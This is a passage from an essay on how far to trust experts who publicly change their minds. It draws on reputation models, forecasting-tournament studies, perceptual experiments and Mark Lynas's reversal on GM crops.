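The chances of 0.6 and 0.2 depend partly on what experts think a change will do to their reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, analysed an adviser who is either smart or mediocre and reports twice to an employer, with better information the second time. The mediocre adviser's first piece of information is no better than a coin toss. Once the truth is known, the employer uses both reports to judge the adviser's ability.

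If both types report honestly, Li's ranking runs from the adviser who was right both times, through one who changed from wrong to right and one who changed from right to wrong, down to one who was wrong both times. To put numbers on it, suppose that a smart adviser's information is right 60% of the time at first and 90% of the time later, and that a mediocre adviser's later information is right 70% of the time. An employer who began 70% confident that the adviser was smart should end at

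- 78% if both reports were right;
- 71% if the adviser changed to the right answer;
- 48% if the adviser changed to the wrong answer;
- 38% if both reports were wrong.

Switching to the right answer therefore leaves the adviser's reputation almost unchanged. The reputation ends up lower than if the adviser had been right all along, but much higher than if the adviser had repeated the mistake.

Before the truth is known, the employer can see only whether the two reports agree. With these numbers, a smart adviser's two pieces of information conflict 42% of the time and a mediocre adviser's 50% of the time, so an honest change of mind is a slight sign of mediocrity. But a mediocre adviser may hide a change by repeating the first report. This is a gamble, since it earns the best reputation if the report was right and the worst if it was wrong. Mediocre advisers trust their later information less,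 and Li shows that they can be more willing to gamble when smart advisers' information improves faster. If mediocre advisers repeat themselves in more than 16% of the cases where their information conflicts, a change of mind becomes a sign of ability.

Advisers can be strongly tempted to repeat a first report despite better information. In one of Li's examples, only one adviser in a thousand is smart, and a mediocre adviser's second piece of information is 90% accurate. When it contradicts the adviser's worthless first report, the mediocre adviser still repeats that report half the time. Listeners who punish every change of mind may therefore see fewer bad changes, but they will also hear less of what experts have learned.

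### Carry-over to other subjects

The calculation so far has used accuracy rates of 80% for responsive experts and 55% for unresponsive experts on all their other claims. Those rates are most plausible for claims that draw on the same evidence and skills as the view the expert gave up. The gap may be smaller on a distant subject, because expertise is narrow.

Let k stand for the carry-over, which is the size of the gap on another subject as a share of the 25-point gap on the original one. If the average accuracy on both subjects is 72.5%, then

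expected accuracy elsewhere = 72.5% + k × (expected accuracy on the original subject − 72.5%).

| Carry-over | Case A, change | Case A, no change | Case B, change | Case A, change, old view wrong | Case B, change, old view wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 68.5% | 64.2% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 74.7% | 70.5% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| 0.2 | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| 0 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

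If the carry-over is zero, the change of view doesn't affect how much to trust the expert's claims on another subject. The listener may have learned a lot about whether the expert is responsive, but responsive and unresponsive experts are equally accurate on that other subject. Average accuracy there may also be much lower than 72.5%. If a chemist's medical claims are right only 55% of the time, a carry-over of 0.2 and a well-timed change of mind about chemistry would raise the estimate to about 56%.

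Scientists seem to assume some carry-over when they read one another's work. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared researchers who had an article retracted with similar researchers who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted articles fell by an extra 10% on average, which fits the idea that readers concluded the work had been mediocre all along. Readers may even extend their distrust to other people's claims. An earlier study by Azoulay, Krieger and two co-authors found that a retraction reduced citations to other papers in the same subfield by 6%, according to MIT News. But readers may overestimate how much one bad paper reveals about the others, and the right value of k depends on how well accuracy on one question predicts accuracy on the next.

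The carry-over, k, can differ among one expert's claims. Suppose an economist gives up a confident view about inflation although no new evidence has appeared. For claims that relied on the same statistical method, k may be close to 1, and a listener should expect them to be right about 64% of the time. For the economist's claims about trade, which relied on other data and methods, k might be 0.2, and the listener should expect them to be right about 71% of the time. For the economist's advice on diet, which the listener already had little reason to trust, k may be zero, and the change of view should not lower that trust further.

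## Whether people who revise their views are more accurate

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that people who are right a lot also change their minds a lot. The case for raising trust depends on something like this being true, and the case for lowering it depends on roughly the opposite. Psychologists have tested the idea using hundreds of thousands of forecasts about world politics.

Studies of people who revise their views have different implications for a listener depending on which claims the studies compare. Someone's second answer to a question may be more accurate than their first, even if their answers to other questions are no more accurate than anyone else's.

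### Experts who turned out to be wrong

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to put probabilities on political events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes about 20 years of this research. According to LeCompte's review of the book, the average expert barely did better than random guessing, but some experts consistently did better than others.

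Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticize their own. The foxes forecast more accurately. Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their views after the outcome of a forecast was known with the change that Bayes' theorem required. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60% of it and hedgehogs made 80%.

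If a failed forecast should lower an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would lower it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Foxes responded almost equally to failure and success, while hedgehogs learned mainly from their successes, and some became more confident after being wrong.

Many experts who had been wrong argued that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had been unlucky. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998), Tetlock examined the first of these excuses. Experts tended to deny that history could easily have gone otherwise when their theories explained its course, but they readily said that their own failed forecasts had almost come true. Experts who liked simple, settled answers did this more than others.

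These results support the case for raising trust, because the experts who were more willing to accept that they had been wrong were also better forecasters in general. The foxes resemble the responsive experts in Case A, although Tetlock measured how far people's views moved, not how many people changed sides. But foxes also predicted less upheaval and made fewer extreme forecasts than hedgehogs, which would have improved their scores even if they had never revised anything.

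Experts who are easily persuaded by good arguments may also be easily swayed by vivid stories. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they judged each one more likely, and the probabilities they gave the alternatives added up to more than 100%. Foxes, who are more open-minded than hedgehogs, were more prone to this, and there is limited evidence that the exercise made their forecasts worse.

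### How often forecasters update

In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within the next three months. Participants gave probabilities and could change them until the question closed. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who answered questions from a set of 199 over two years.

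The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), because it adds the squared errors for every possible answer. If a forecaster gives "yes" a 75% chance, "no" gets 25%. When the answer turns out to be yes, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A 75% forecast of yes gets a Brier score of 1.125 when the answer is no. A 50% forecast always scores 0.5. On yes-or-no questions, these scores are twice those on the 0-to-1 version. A forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance of yes is 75% expects a score of 0.375 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.5 by saying 100%.

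Participants' average score was 0.30, where lower is better, against 0.53 for assigning equal chances to every answer. People who made more forecasts per question tended to score better, with a correlation of −0.49. Accuracy was less closely related to intelligence (−0.22) and to results on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking (−0.10). Most people rarely updated, and the average was about 1.6 forecasts per question, counting the first.

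However, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared when Mellers and colleagues counted only people's first forecasts, and grew when they counted only last forecasts. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else on a question, but they kept their answers current. This is a good reason to trust an expert's opinion on a question the expert keeps returning to, but not an opinion the expert formed years ago and hasn't looked at since.

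### Small revisions and large ones

A celebrated change of mind is usually a single large revision, which people who update often may never make. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) measured how often forecasters revised separately from how large their revisions were. They used four years of data from the same tournament, covering 515 forecasters who worked alone and 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less.

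If a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%, Atanasov and colleagues would count three forecasts and one confirmation. The two revisions are 20 and 36 points, an average of 28 points.

They then randomly split each person's questions in half, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. This design makes the study unusually relevant to an expert's other claims, because it tests whether the way people revise some answers predicts their accuracy on different questions. The table divides forecasters at the median for each habit. The medians were 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per revision.

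| Revisions on one half of the questions | Average Brier score on the other half |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The size of people's revisions had a correlation of 0.45 with their Brier scores on the other questions, so people who made larger revisions tended to be less accurate. The frequency of revisions had a correlation of −0.32 with Brier scores, so people who revised more often tended to be more accurate. Among 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions were again more accurate.

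As in the earlier study, frequent updaters had ordinary first forecasts and unusually good last ones. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start. Atanasov and colleagues think these people made small revisions because they had less to correct, and that forecasters could generally tell how much to trust their earlier answers.

People who made large revisions to their forecasts on some questions tended to give worse first forecasts on others. This is the best evidence for lowering trust in an expert's other claims after a change of view, because a claim the expert has never revised is much like a first forecast.

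Forecasters who made large revisions caught up a good deal in accuracy. By the last forecast, the link between large revisions and inaccuracy was only about a third as strong as at the first. Atanasov and colleagues also calculated that smaller revisions by everyone would have made final forecasts up to 4% worse. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have made them 0.3% better, and 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions. The large revisions were therefore not necessarily mistakes, and an expert who needs to make a large correction should still make it.

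A randomized experiment within the tournament supports the idea that small revisions come from better first answers. The organizers gave about half the participants an hour of training in starting from how often similar events had happened and averaging several sources of information. The training included no advice to make small revisions, but trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones, and their revisions were 12% smaller on average.

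The study also gives some reason to doubt that a dramatic reversal shows an open mind. People who frequently revised their views scored somewhat higher on open-minded thinking and knew more about politics. People who made large revisions were about as open-minded as others on the questionnaire, but scored lower on tests of reasoning.

Forecasters who re-entered an old number were slightly less accurate than others who updated equally often. But without adjusting for how often people updated, the correlation was only 0.04, so knowing that someone had confirmed an earlier view was almost no help in predicting their accuracy. Re-entering a number is also much less informative than the detailed replies an expert might publish when declining to change a view.

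The advantage of small revisions may depend on the kind of question. About 73% of the questions were about whether something would happen by a certain date, and it did not. On a question about whether a president will lose power by May, for example, a forecaster can improve by lowering the estimate a little each week he stays in power, without any special insight. On the remaining questions, the size of revisions was only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant, but only 165 forecasters had answered enough of these questions to be included.

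Small revisions can even be a bad sign. Atanasov and colleagues cite research on companies whose experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts of product demand. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while large ones improved them. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that some experts made small changes to look competent and attentive.

### Whether good forecasters stay good

A listener can infer something about an expert's other claims from an error or a correction only if accuracy persists from one question to the next. Mellers and colleagues tested this by ranking forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each forecaster had attempted about 15. They then followed the 100 best and the 100 worst through the rest of the two years. The best group remained more accurate throughout, by an average of 0.54 on a scale adjusted for each question's difficulty, a gap of more than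 half a standard deviation.

People who did well on one kind of question also tended to do well on others. Mellers and colleagues found this when they sorted the questions by region of the world, form of the answer and how long they stayed open. Tetlock had found that experts who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. This is evidence that what we learn about an expert in one field can sometimes apply to others, though all of these questions were about public affairs.

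Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also describe forecasting skill as a stable trait. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, people's accuracy on one random half of their questions had a correlation of 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half. That is high, but each half contained about 56 questions on average. A standard formula from the theory of mental testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how well a single question would do. If r is the correlation between two single questions, the correlation between two sets of n questions is

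n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With n at 56 and a result of 0.75, r is about 0.05. A forecaster's score on one question is therefore a very weak predictor of their score on any other, though their average over dozens of questions is a good measure of their overall accuracy. Someone who misjudged one election may well be right about the next.

This gives a rough check on the earlier calculation with responsive and unresponsive experts. The accuracy rates assumed in that calculation, together with the assumption that 70% of experts are responsive, imply a correlation of about 0.07 between being right on one claim and being right on another. The assumed gap between the two types is therefore about as large as the differences among real forecasters, though the comparison is inexact because a Brier score measures more than whether someone was right. Expected accuracy in the calculation usually changed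 by a few percentage points, and nothing in the tournament suggests that the changes should be much larger.

Past accuracy also predicted forecasters' accuracy much better than the way they revised did. Once Atanasov and colleagues accounted for forecasters' scores on one half of the questions, the size of the forecasters' revisions added only about a quarter as much to the prediction for the other half as it had before, and the frequency of revisions added about half as much as before. A listener who knows how an expert's earlier claims turned out should therefore rely mainly on that record, as Goldman recommended, and give a change of mind only a little extra weight.

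People's revisions are more useful for judging their accuracy when they have no track record to check. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using revisions to identify good judges of questions that take a long time to resolve, such as the effects of climate change or the arrival of disruptive technologies. They tested the method only on questions with known answers, so using it for slower questions assumes that the same habits make people accurate on both.

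### Second thoughts in the laboratory

Psychologists have also studied changes of mind in tasks that take seconds. In *On second thoughts*, Stone, Mattingley and Rangelov (2022) reviewed research on tasks ranging from perceptual decisions to multiple-choice tests and concluded that changes of mind often improve performance by correcting initial errors. Woodard cites this review as empirical support for her claim that changing one's mind is connected with improvement.

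In *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed of subsequent changes of mind* (2022), participants judged the changing brightness of images on a screen. Their first answers were right on 66.95% of trials and their final answers on 80.10%. They changed their answers on 23.91% of trials, correcting an error on 18.53% of all trials and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one on 5.38%.

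Most of the changes were therefore corrections. About 77% of the changed answers ended up right, compared with about 81% of the answers people left alone. Changing the answers made them much more accurate than they had been, so an examiner should have welcomed the changes, but should not have trusted the changed answers more than the unchanged ones.

The changes in this experiment followed the evidence, since the early images on those trials favoured the first answer and the later ones favoured the second. Other experiments also found that most changes were corrections, though by smaller margins. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates* (2021), participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They changed their minds on 7.6% of the hard trials, and 61% of those changes corrected an error. On easy trials they changed their minds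 only 1.3% of the time. If public reversals follow the same pattern, an expert who makes one may have been working on a harder question than colleagues who haven't.

People sometimes change their minds without any new evidence. The 11 participants in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (2020) were told to answer only after the images had disappeared, and they still reversed about 3% of their choices. Most of these reversals came too late to be explained by the last images still passing through the visual system. People can evidently keep thinking about what they have already seen, so it is less safe to assume that an expert who reverses a view without new data has reasoned badly.

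Rangelov also said, in the University of Queensland's *Don't think twice about changing your mind* (2022), that most people don't switch when given the chance to change a decision. If people switch only when they strongly suspect a mistake, the changes researchers observe will be right more often than they would be if people switched more freely. A high rate of corrections is therefore a reason to take a person's second thoughts seriously, but it doesn't show that people should change their minds more often.

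These experiments compare answers given by the same person. They support Woodard's view that a revised judgement deserves attention, and so give some reason to trust the expert's new position. They do not test whether people who often correct their answers about moving dots give better first answers to other questions.

### From short questions to public reversals

Forecasters in the tournament usually learned the right answer within months and could see their scores throughout, which gave them a chance to discover which of their habits worked. Someone who predicts the effects of a technology over 30 years may never get such feedback. Researchers can study long-range forecasts, but it takes most of a career. In 2022 and 2023, for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made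 in 1988 and 1997.

The forecasters also had little reason to hide a change of mind. They earned gift certificates for taking part, and their accuracy affected only their place in the rankings. None of them had built a career on a particular forecast. People who revise a forecast on a website may be quite different from people who publicly renounce a view that made them famous.

Evidence about a famous view may also come from a few highly informative results, as it does in clinical drug trials. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their tournament findings may not hold in such settings, where large shifts are common. Forecasters who made large, infrequent revisions had the worst scores in the tournament, but a researcher who changes sides after a drug trial may be revising only as much as the evidence warrants.

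The main limitation is that the studies measured people's habits over many revisions, while a listener usually sees only one. The correlation of 0.45 was between the average size of a person's revisions and their Brier scores on other questions, and people were only fairly consistent from one revision to the next. The Spearman–Brown formula, with about 20 revised questions in each half, suggests that the size of a single revision would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with a person's scores on other questions, which would account for about 4% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. If well-known reversals are similar, a listener who knows only that an expert moved a long way on one question should trust the expert's other claims very slightly less, and should be ready to ignore even that if strong new evidence explains the move.

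## What a public change of view costs or earns the expert

Forecasters in a tournament can revise a number without risking a job or a friendship. The British environmental writer Mark Lynas had more at stake when he spoke at the Oxford Farming Conference in January 2013. He apologized for spending several years ripping up genetically modified (GM) crops and for helping to start the movement against them in the mid-1990s. He now thought the crops were safe and could benefit the environment.

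A change of view can show commitment to the truth, as Shields argues, only if the expert expected to be worse off for it. Lynas clearly made enemies, but he also became much better known.

### What Lynas lost and gained

According to Discover's *Mark Lynas Responds to His Detractors*, campaigners against GM crops were still angry nearly a month after Lynas's speech. Some repeated a 2011 accusation, which he denied, that he had become an ambassador for the biotechnology industry. But the speech also attracted attention around the world, and many people applauded it.

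Lynas had changed his mind several years before he gave the speech. His reasons for adopting the new view may therefore have differed from his reasons for announcing it so dramatically, since a person can give up a belief reluctantly and still enjoy telling the story later.

The director of GM Watch, a group opposed to biotechnology, wrote that none of the leading figures from the 1990s he had contacted regarded Lynas as a founder or leader of the movement. Alice Bell, a British academic and science writer, asked whether people had overhyped his activism, and thought the question mattered because conversion stories are persuasive. Lynas replied that some media had exaggerated his role, but that he had claimed only to have "helped to start" the movement. He said he had led the occupation of an office of the agricultural company Monsanto in about 1996 and had destroyed crops at night. He would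 not name the others involved because some of the actions were crimes.

An outsider can't easily settle this dispute. But converts who expect credit for changing sides have a further reason to exaggerate how committed they once were, beyond the flattering memory that Barnes described.

The same interview offers a small test of Lynas's other claims. He said that the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, funded GM Watch and in effect paid it to smear him. The association replied that it had bought a £200 subscription in 2011. Lynas then withdrew the allegation and apologized for making it without enough evidence. He could cite a statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science on the safety of GM crops, but he had no comparable source on his opponents' finances. Changing his mind about the crops did not stop him from jumping to a conclusion about the people who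 still opposed them.

### Newcomers and veterans

Economists have modeled what people gain or lose by changing course when others are judging their ability. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a manager who adjusts an investment as new information arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager overreacts to new information at first, but eventually won't change the investment even when new information justifies it.

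In their model, as Li explains it, observers can't see how good the manager's information is, so they infer it from how much the investment changes. An example shows why the same change can look good early and bad later. Suppose all managers start from a standard estimate of a project's value, which is typically off by €10 million. Each month, an able manager gets new information that is typically off by €5 million, and a weaker manager gets information that is typically off by €20 million. In the first month, the able manager should move 80% of the way from the standard estimate to the figure the new information suggests, and the weaker manager only 20%. If both are honest, the typical size of their revisions (the standard deviation) is as follows.

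| Month | Able manager | Weaker manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8.9 million | €4.5 million |
| 2 | €3.0 million | €3.7 million |
| 3 | €1.8 million | €3.1 million |

A large revision in the first month suggests ability, because weak information wouldn't justify it. From the second month on, a large revision suggests the opposite, because an able manager would already have been close to the right figure. Managers who understand this have a reason to revise too much in the first month and too little in later ones. The first revision is also easier to make because it corrects somebody else's standard estimate, while in every later revision managers admit that their own earlier figure was wrong.

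By this reasoning, a newcomer who breaks dramatically with a field's accepted view may be trying to impress people. A veteran who gives up a view they have defended in print is acting against their own interest, which is better evidence of honesty. But the table also shows why observers might doubt the veteran's ability, since someone with good information should rarely need a large correction so late unless strong new evidence has appeared.

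### How much people value consistency

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, model people who make the same choice twice in public. Strong decision-makers know which option is right for them and choose it both times. The others rely on imperfect information, and their second piece of information, which is at least as good as the first, may contradict it. If so, they can follow the better information or repeat their first choice in order to look strong. They repeat it if

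share of strong people × value of reputation ≥ 1 − 2 × chance that the first choice was right.

Being right is worth 1 in this formula, and the right-hand side is what a person expects to lose by repeating the first choice. Suppose half of all people are strong, and the others' information is right 60% of the time at first and 80% of the time later. When the earlier and later information conflict, the first choice has only a 27% chance of being right, so repeating it lowers their expected payoff by about 0.45. They will still repeat it if avoiding a reputation for weakness is worth at least 0.91 to them, nearly as much as being right. Everyone then looks consistent, so observers learn nothing from consistency.

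Falk and Zimmermann tested this with 64 people acting as agents and 32 as principals, or employers. Agents saw two texts for a minute each and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. Everyone knew that the number was the same in both texts. Each principal then chose one of two agents for a similar task, knowing only how far apart each agent's two estimates were. Principals earned more if their agent was accurate, and an agent earned €10 for being chosen.

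Three quarters of the principals chose the agent whose estimates were closer together. Agents whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31.

Another 72 people made the same two estimates with no principal to impress. Their estimates differed by 53.8 on average, compared with 17.3 for the agents competing to be chosen. Among these 72 people, those with more consistent estimates were also more accurate, and the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.43. Among the competing agents, the correlation was not significant. The principals' rule of favoring consistent agents would have worked if the agents had not expected it.

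The later published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), also concludes that consistency goes with skill and that people value it in others. This supports Shields's assumption that people lose something by changing their minds. But the principals heard no reasons, and the second text gave the agents only another minute with the same kind of evidence. The experiment is therefore closer to Case B, where some distrust is justified, than to Case A, where strong new evidence has appeared.

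Falk and Zimmermann expect people to react differently when circumstances have clearly changed, because sticking to an old position may then look rigid or even stupid. They think this is why politicians work so hard to explain their changes of mind. Experts also have a reason to say that new evidence persuaded them, whether or not it did. A listener can sometimes check this by comparing the date of the evidence with the date of the change.

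### Sticking to an earlier answer

Once people have told someone their opinion, they become less willing to use new information. In a second experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000, and were paid more for accurate estimates. First, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The other 26 got the same information before giving any estimate.

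In the group that had not yet answered, 54% gave a final estimate within 300 of the earlier average. Of the 28 people who had already answered, only about 28% did so, and the group's final estimates were on average 512 further from the truth. Most of these people should have moved towards the average, since only five had started closer to the right number than the average was.

These people had told only one experimenter their answer, and their careers did not depend on it. Experts who have published a view have more to lose, so they may need stronger evidence before they publicly abandon it. If so, a novice who hears of a reversal has more reason to suspect that strong evidence exists. The experiment also gives the novice a reason to be wary of colleagues who haven't changed their minds, since some may be ignoring evidence they would have used if they had never taken a position.

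Even a casual answer can influence what people do later. Falk and Zimmermann asked 32 people, in the middle of a survey, how much of €15 they would give to charity. The average answer was €4.27. When the researchers later gave them €15, they donated €5.38 on average, and about two thirds donated exactly the amount they had named. Another 32 people, who had not answered the hypothetical question, donated €7.63 on average. An expert who gives a journalist an offhand opinion may similarly defend it for years.

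Overconfident people may be especially unwilling to back down in public. In *Pride before the fall*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017) studied escalation of commitment, or investing more in a course of action that is going badly. Overconfident people did this more than others when their decisions were public, but not when they were private. They also tended to be more sensitive about their reputations.

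If experts behave the same way, those who admit a mistake are not a representative sample of those who made it. In the earlier example of 1,000 experts who dismissed a claim, up to 19 calibrated experts and 20 overconfident ones later came to think it had a 50% chance of being true. If all the calibrated experts said so publicly but only half of the overconfident ones did, about two thirds of the public converts would be calibrated. The size of the change would still suggest that many converts had been overconfident, but their willingness to admit the change would count in their favour.

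### When a change of mind looks good

In Li's model, an adviser reports twice, and a change of mind is a sign of ability if mediocre advisers repeat their first report often enough. Employers make repeating the first report more tempting if they pay a large premium for advisers they consider excellent.

Li suggests that employers may value changes of mind more when mistakes would be catastrophic, as in decisions about wars or preparations for major natural disasters. In routine work, such as short-term forecasts of demand for an existing product, employers may have better reason to value consistency. If mediocre advisers' information improves faster than smart advisers' information, both may repeat their first report, which makes the second report useless.

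An employer can avoid the problem by asking for only one report, after all the information is in. The adviser then has no earlier answer to defend, but the employer loses whatever the adviser knew at first. Asking at the end for both the first impression and the final one does not help, because the adviser can report a first impression that matches the final one and so look both consistent and accurate.

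An expert who changes their view may misreport what they believed before. They can claim to have had doubts all along to look consistent, or deny having had any to get credit for converting. Articles and interviews from before the change are therefore better evidence of the expert's earlier view than their later account.

Concern for reputation can distort even a single report. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert whom others will judge by comparing the report with what happened. They find that the expert typically does not want to reveal their exact observation and can credibly communicate only part of it. For example, the expert may report only "high" or "low" despite knowing something much more precise.

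An expert who says only "likely" or "unlikely" can make a gradual change of view look sudden. Suppose the expert's confidence in a claim rises from 10% to 45% over several years. The public hears "unlikely" the whole time. A further rise to 55% then sounds like a complete reversal, although most of the change happened earlier. Listeners who want to know how much the latest evidence moved the expert need to ask for the probabilities, including those the expert never announced.

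To judge whether a change of view was a sacrifice, a novice needs to know what the expert expected to happen when they decided to make it. A scientist who expected to lose a grant and unexpectedly became famous has given just as much evidence of honesty as one who did lose the grant. A scientist who expected a lucrative book contract made no sacrifice for the truth, even if the contract never came. It also matters whose approval the expert wanted. Lynas could have expected his old allies to be furious, but if he already cared more about the opinion of scientists, his allies' anger would have hurt him less than outsiders might think.

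### The Lynas experiment

Some early research suggests that audiences favour speakers who have changed their view. *Conversion messages and attitude change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1973 experiment by Donald Dutton in which speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy, and changed more opinions, than speakers who delivered their organization's usual message. In a 1975 study of messages against alcohol, people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller. But the reformed alcoholic had also experienced alcoholism, so listeners may have been responding to that experience rather than to the change. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues later ran a more direct test, using material from Lynas's speech.

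Lyons and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three videos edited from Lynas's talk:

- In a 90-second video, he simply argued for GM crops. He said that they need less insecticide, bring billions of dollars in benefits to farmers in developing countries, are popular enough that farmers have pirated them, and are safer and more precise than conventional breeding.
- In an 83-second video, he listed the opposite beliefs he used to hold, called them myths, and made the same four claims.
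- In a video of three and a quarter minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had relied on science when he campaigned about climate change, realized that the movement against GM crops was anti-scientific, and began to read the research.

Viewers then answered questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing GM crops. They also rated Lynas's sincerity, honesty, trustworthiness, reliability, accuracy and expertise, and the strength of his four arguments.

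Both conversion videos made the arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed the ratings of Lynas himself. The shorter one raised his credibility by 0.02 points and the longer one by 0.13, and neither difference was statistically significant. Viewers of these videos also did not rate him as significantly more thoughtful, better informed or freer from manipulation by others.

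The main analysis, which included 597 of the participants, examined how the videos might have influenced attitudes to GM food, measured on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. For each conversion video, the increase in perceived argument strength accounted for a shift of about 0.15 in favour of GM food, while credibility accounted for about 0.01. Lyons and colleagues report no effect through credibility. For the longer video, the statistical interval around the 0.01 narrowly excludes zero, but an effect that small would make no practical difference.

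The paths in Lyons and colleagues' results add up to a total shift in attitudes of about 0.08 for the shorter conversion video and 0.13 for the longer one, or 11% and 17% of a standard deviation. They tested the separate paths but not these totals, because they wanted to know how conversion messages work. The evidence that the videos changed attitudes at all is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made the arguments seem stronger.

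Even the result about argument strength may have little to do with conversion. The shorter conversion video differed from the plain one in two ways. Lynas said he had changed his mind, and he answered common objections. Earlier research found that answering objections makes a message more persuasive, whoever delivers it. Lyons himself attributes the result to the message's "two-sided nature" in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* To isolate the effect of conversion, the researchers would have needed another video in which someone who had always supported GM crops answered the same objections.

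Another problem is that viewers gave their opinions of GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked GM food. The questions used to measure each argument's strength even included one about whether the argument had helped the viewer feel confident about GM crops.

The finding about credibility is also less clear than it looks. When the researchers asked whether Lynas had changed his mind, 54% of the people who saw the plain video said yes, compared with more than 90% of those who saw the other videos. If half of the comparison group already thought he was a convert, the experiment would have underestimated any credibility he gained by changing his mind.

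With these reservations, the ratings best fit the view that a change of mind should leave trust nearly unchanged. But people's reactions don't show how they ought to react. Most viewers knew little about GM food, and few considered the issue very important. They also saw only a few minutes of video, too little to judge what Lynas had risked or how strong the evidence had been. A better-informed listener might reasonably have trusted him more or less than they did.

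The viewers also seem to have made little use of Lynas's explanation. Woodard and Bennington both think a novice should consider why an expert changed sides. The longer video spent nearly two more minutes on Lynas's reasons, but its viewers found his arguments no stronger than did people who heard only that he had changed his mind. If audiences generally react this way, experts have little incentive to explain their reasons, even though careful listeners need them.

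The experiment by Lyons and colleagues shows how viewers judged Lynas on GM crops, the subject on which he had changed his view. It does not show how far that judgement affected their trust in him on other subjects, because the researchers did not ask. They could have asked about his books on climate change, which the opening titles mentioned.

### Retracting before someone else finds the mistake

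Scientists who retract a paper can expect some damage to their reputation. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that citations to a scientist's earlier work fall by an extra 10% after a retraction. But journals retract papers for fraud as well as for honest mistakes, and fraud gives readers a very different reason to doubt the author's other work. A scientist who invented data never sincerely held the view that the paper supported, so the retraction is not a change of mind. We therefore can't use the average loss to estimate what someone like Bolnick, whose code was faulty, should expect to lose.

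How much a scientist loses by retracting a paper also depends on what would happen if they kept quiet. Suppose a scientist expects to lose 10% of their citations by retracting, 20% if a critic exposes the error first, and none if nobody finds it. If they care only about citations, they should retract whenever the chance of exposure is above 50%. A retraction is better evidence of honesty when the error was unlikely to come out otherwise, for example because it was in private code or data that nobody else had asked to see.

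## Dissent and the direction of movement within a field

When many experts in a field change their view in the same direction, the shift probably has a common cause, and a listener learns little about any one of them. A change that only one expert makes is more likely to be explained by something about that expert.

In the earlier calculation with 1,000 imaginary experts, 480 changed sides after strong new evidence (Case A), 95 when nothing new had appeared (Case B) and 600 when the change brought a reward (Case C). A listener who hears that about half of a field has changed sides can practically rule out Case B, and so the main reason for lowering trust. But the experts might have changed sides because the evidence is good or because everyone else was doing so.

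### The question put to Arcesilaus

Woodard retells a story from Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers. In the third century BC, someone asked the philosopher Arcesilaus why students left every other school for that of Epicurus, while no Epicurean ever converted to anything else. This was a challenge to Arcesilaus, a sceptic who headed the Academy in Athens, because the one-way movement suggested that Epicurus might be right. Arcesilaus answered, "because men may become eunuchs, but a eunuch never becomes a man." His joke offers another explanation, that becoming an Epicurean does irreversible damage, which could be true whether or not Epicurus was right.

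Woodard calls this pattern asymmetric migration. She imagines discovering that Putnam and Kitcher were typical, and that many philosophers who once dismissed pragmatism later accepted it while few did the reverse. This would be some evidence that pragmatism stands up to long scrutiny, unless something else explained the movement.

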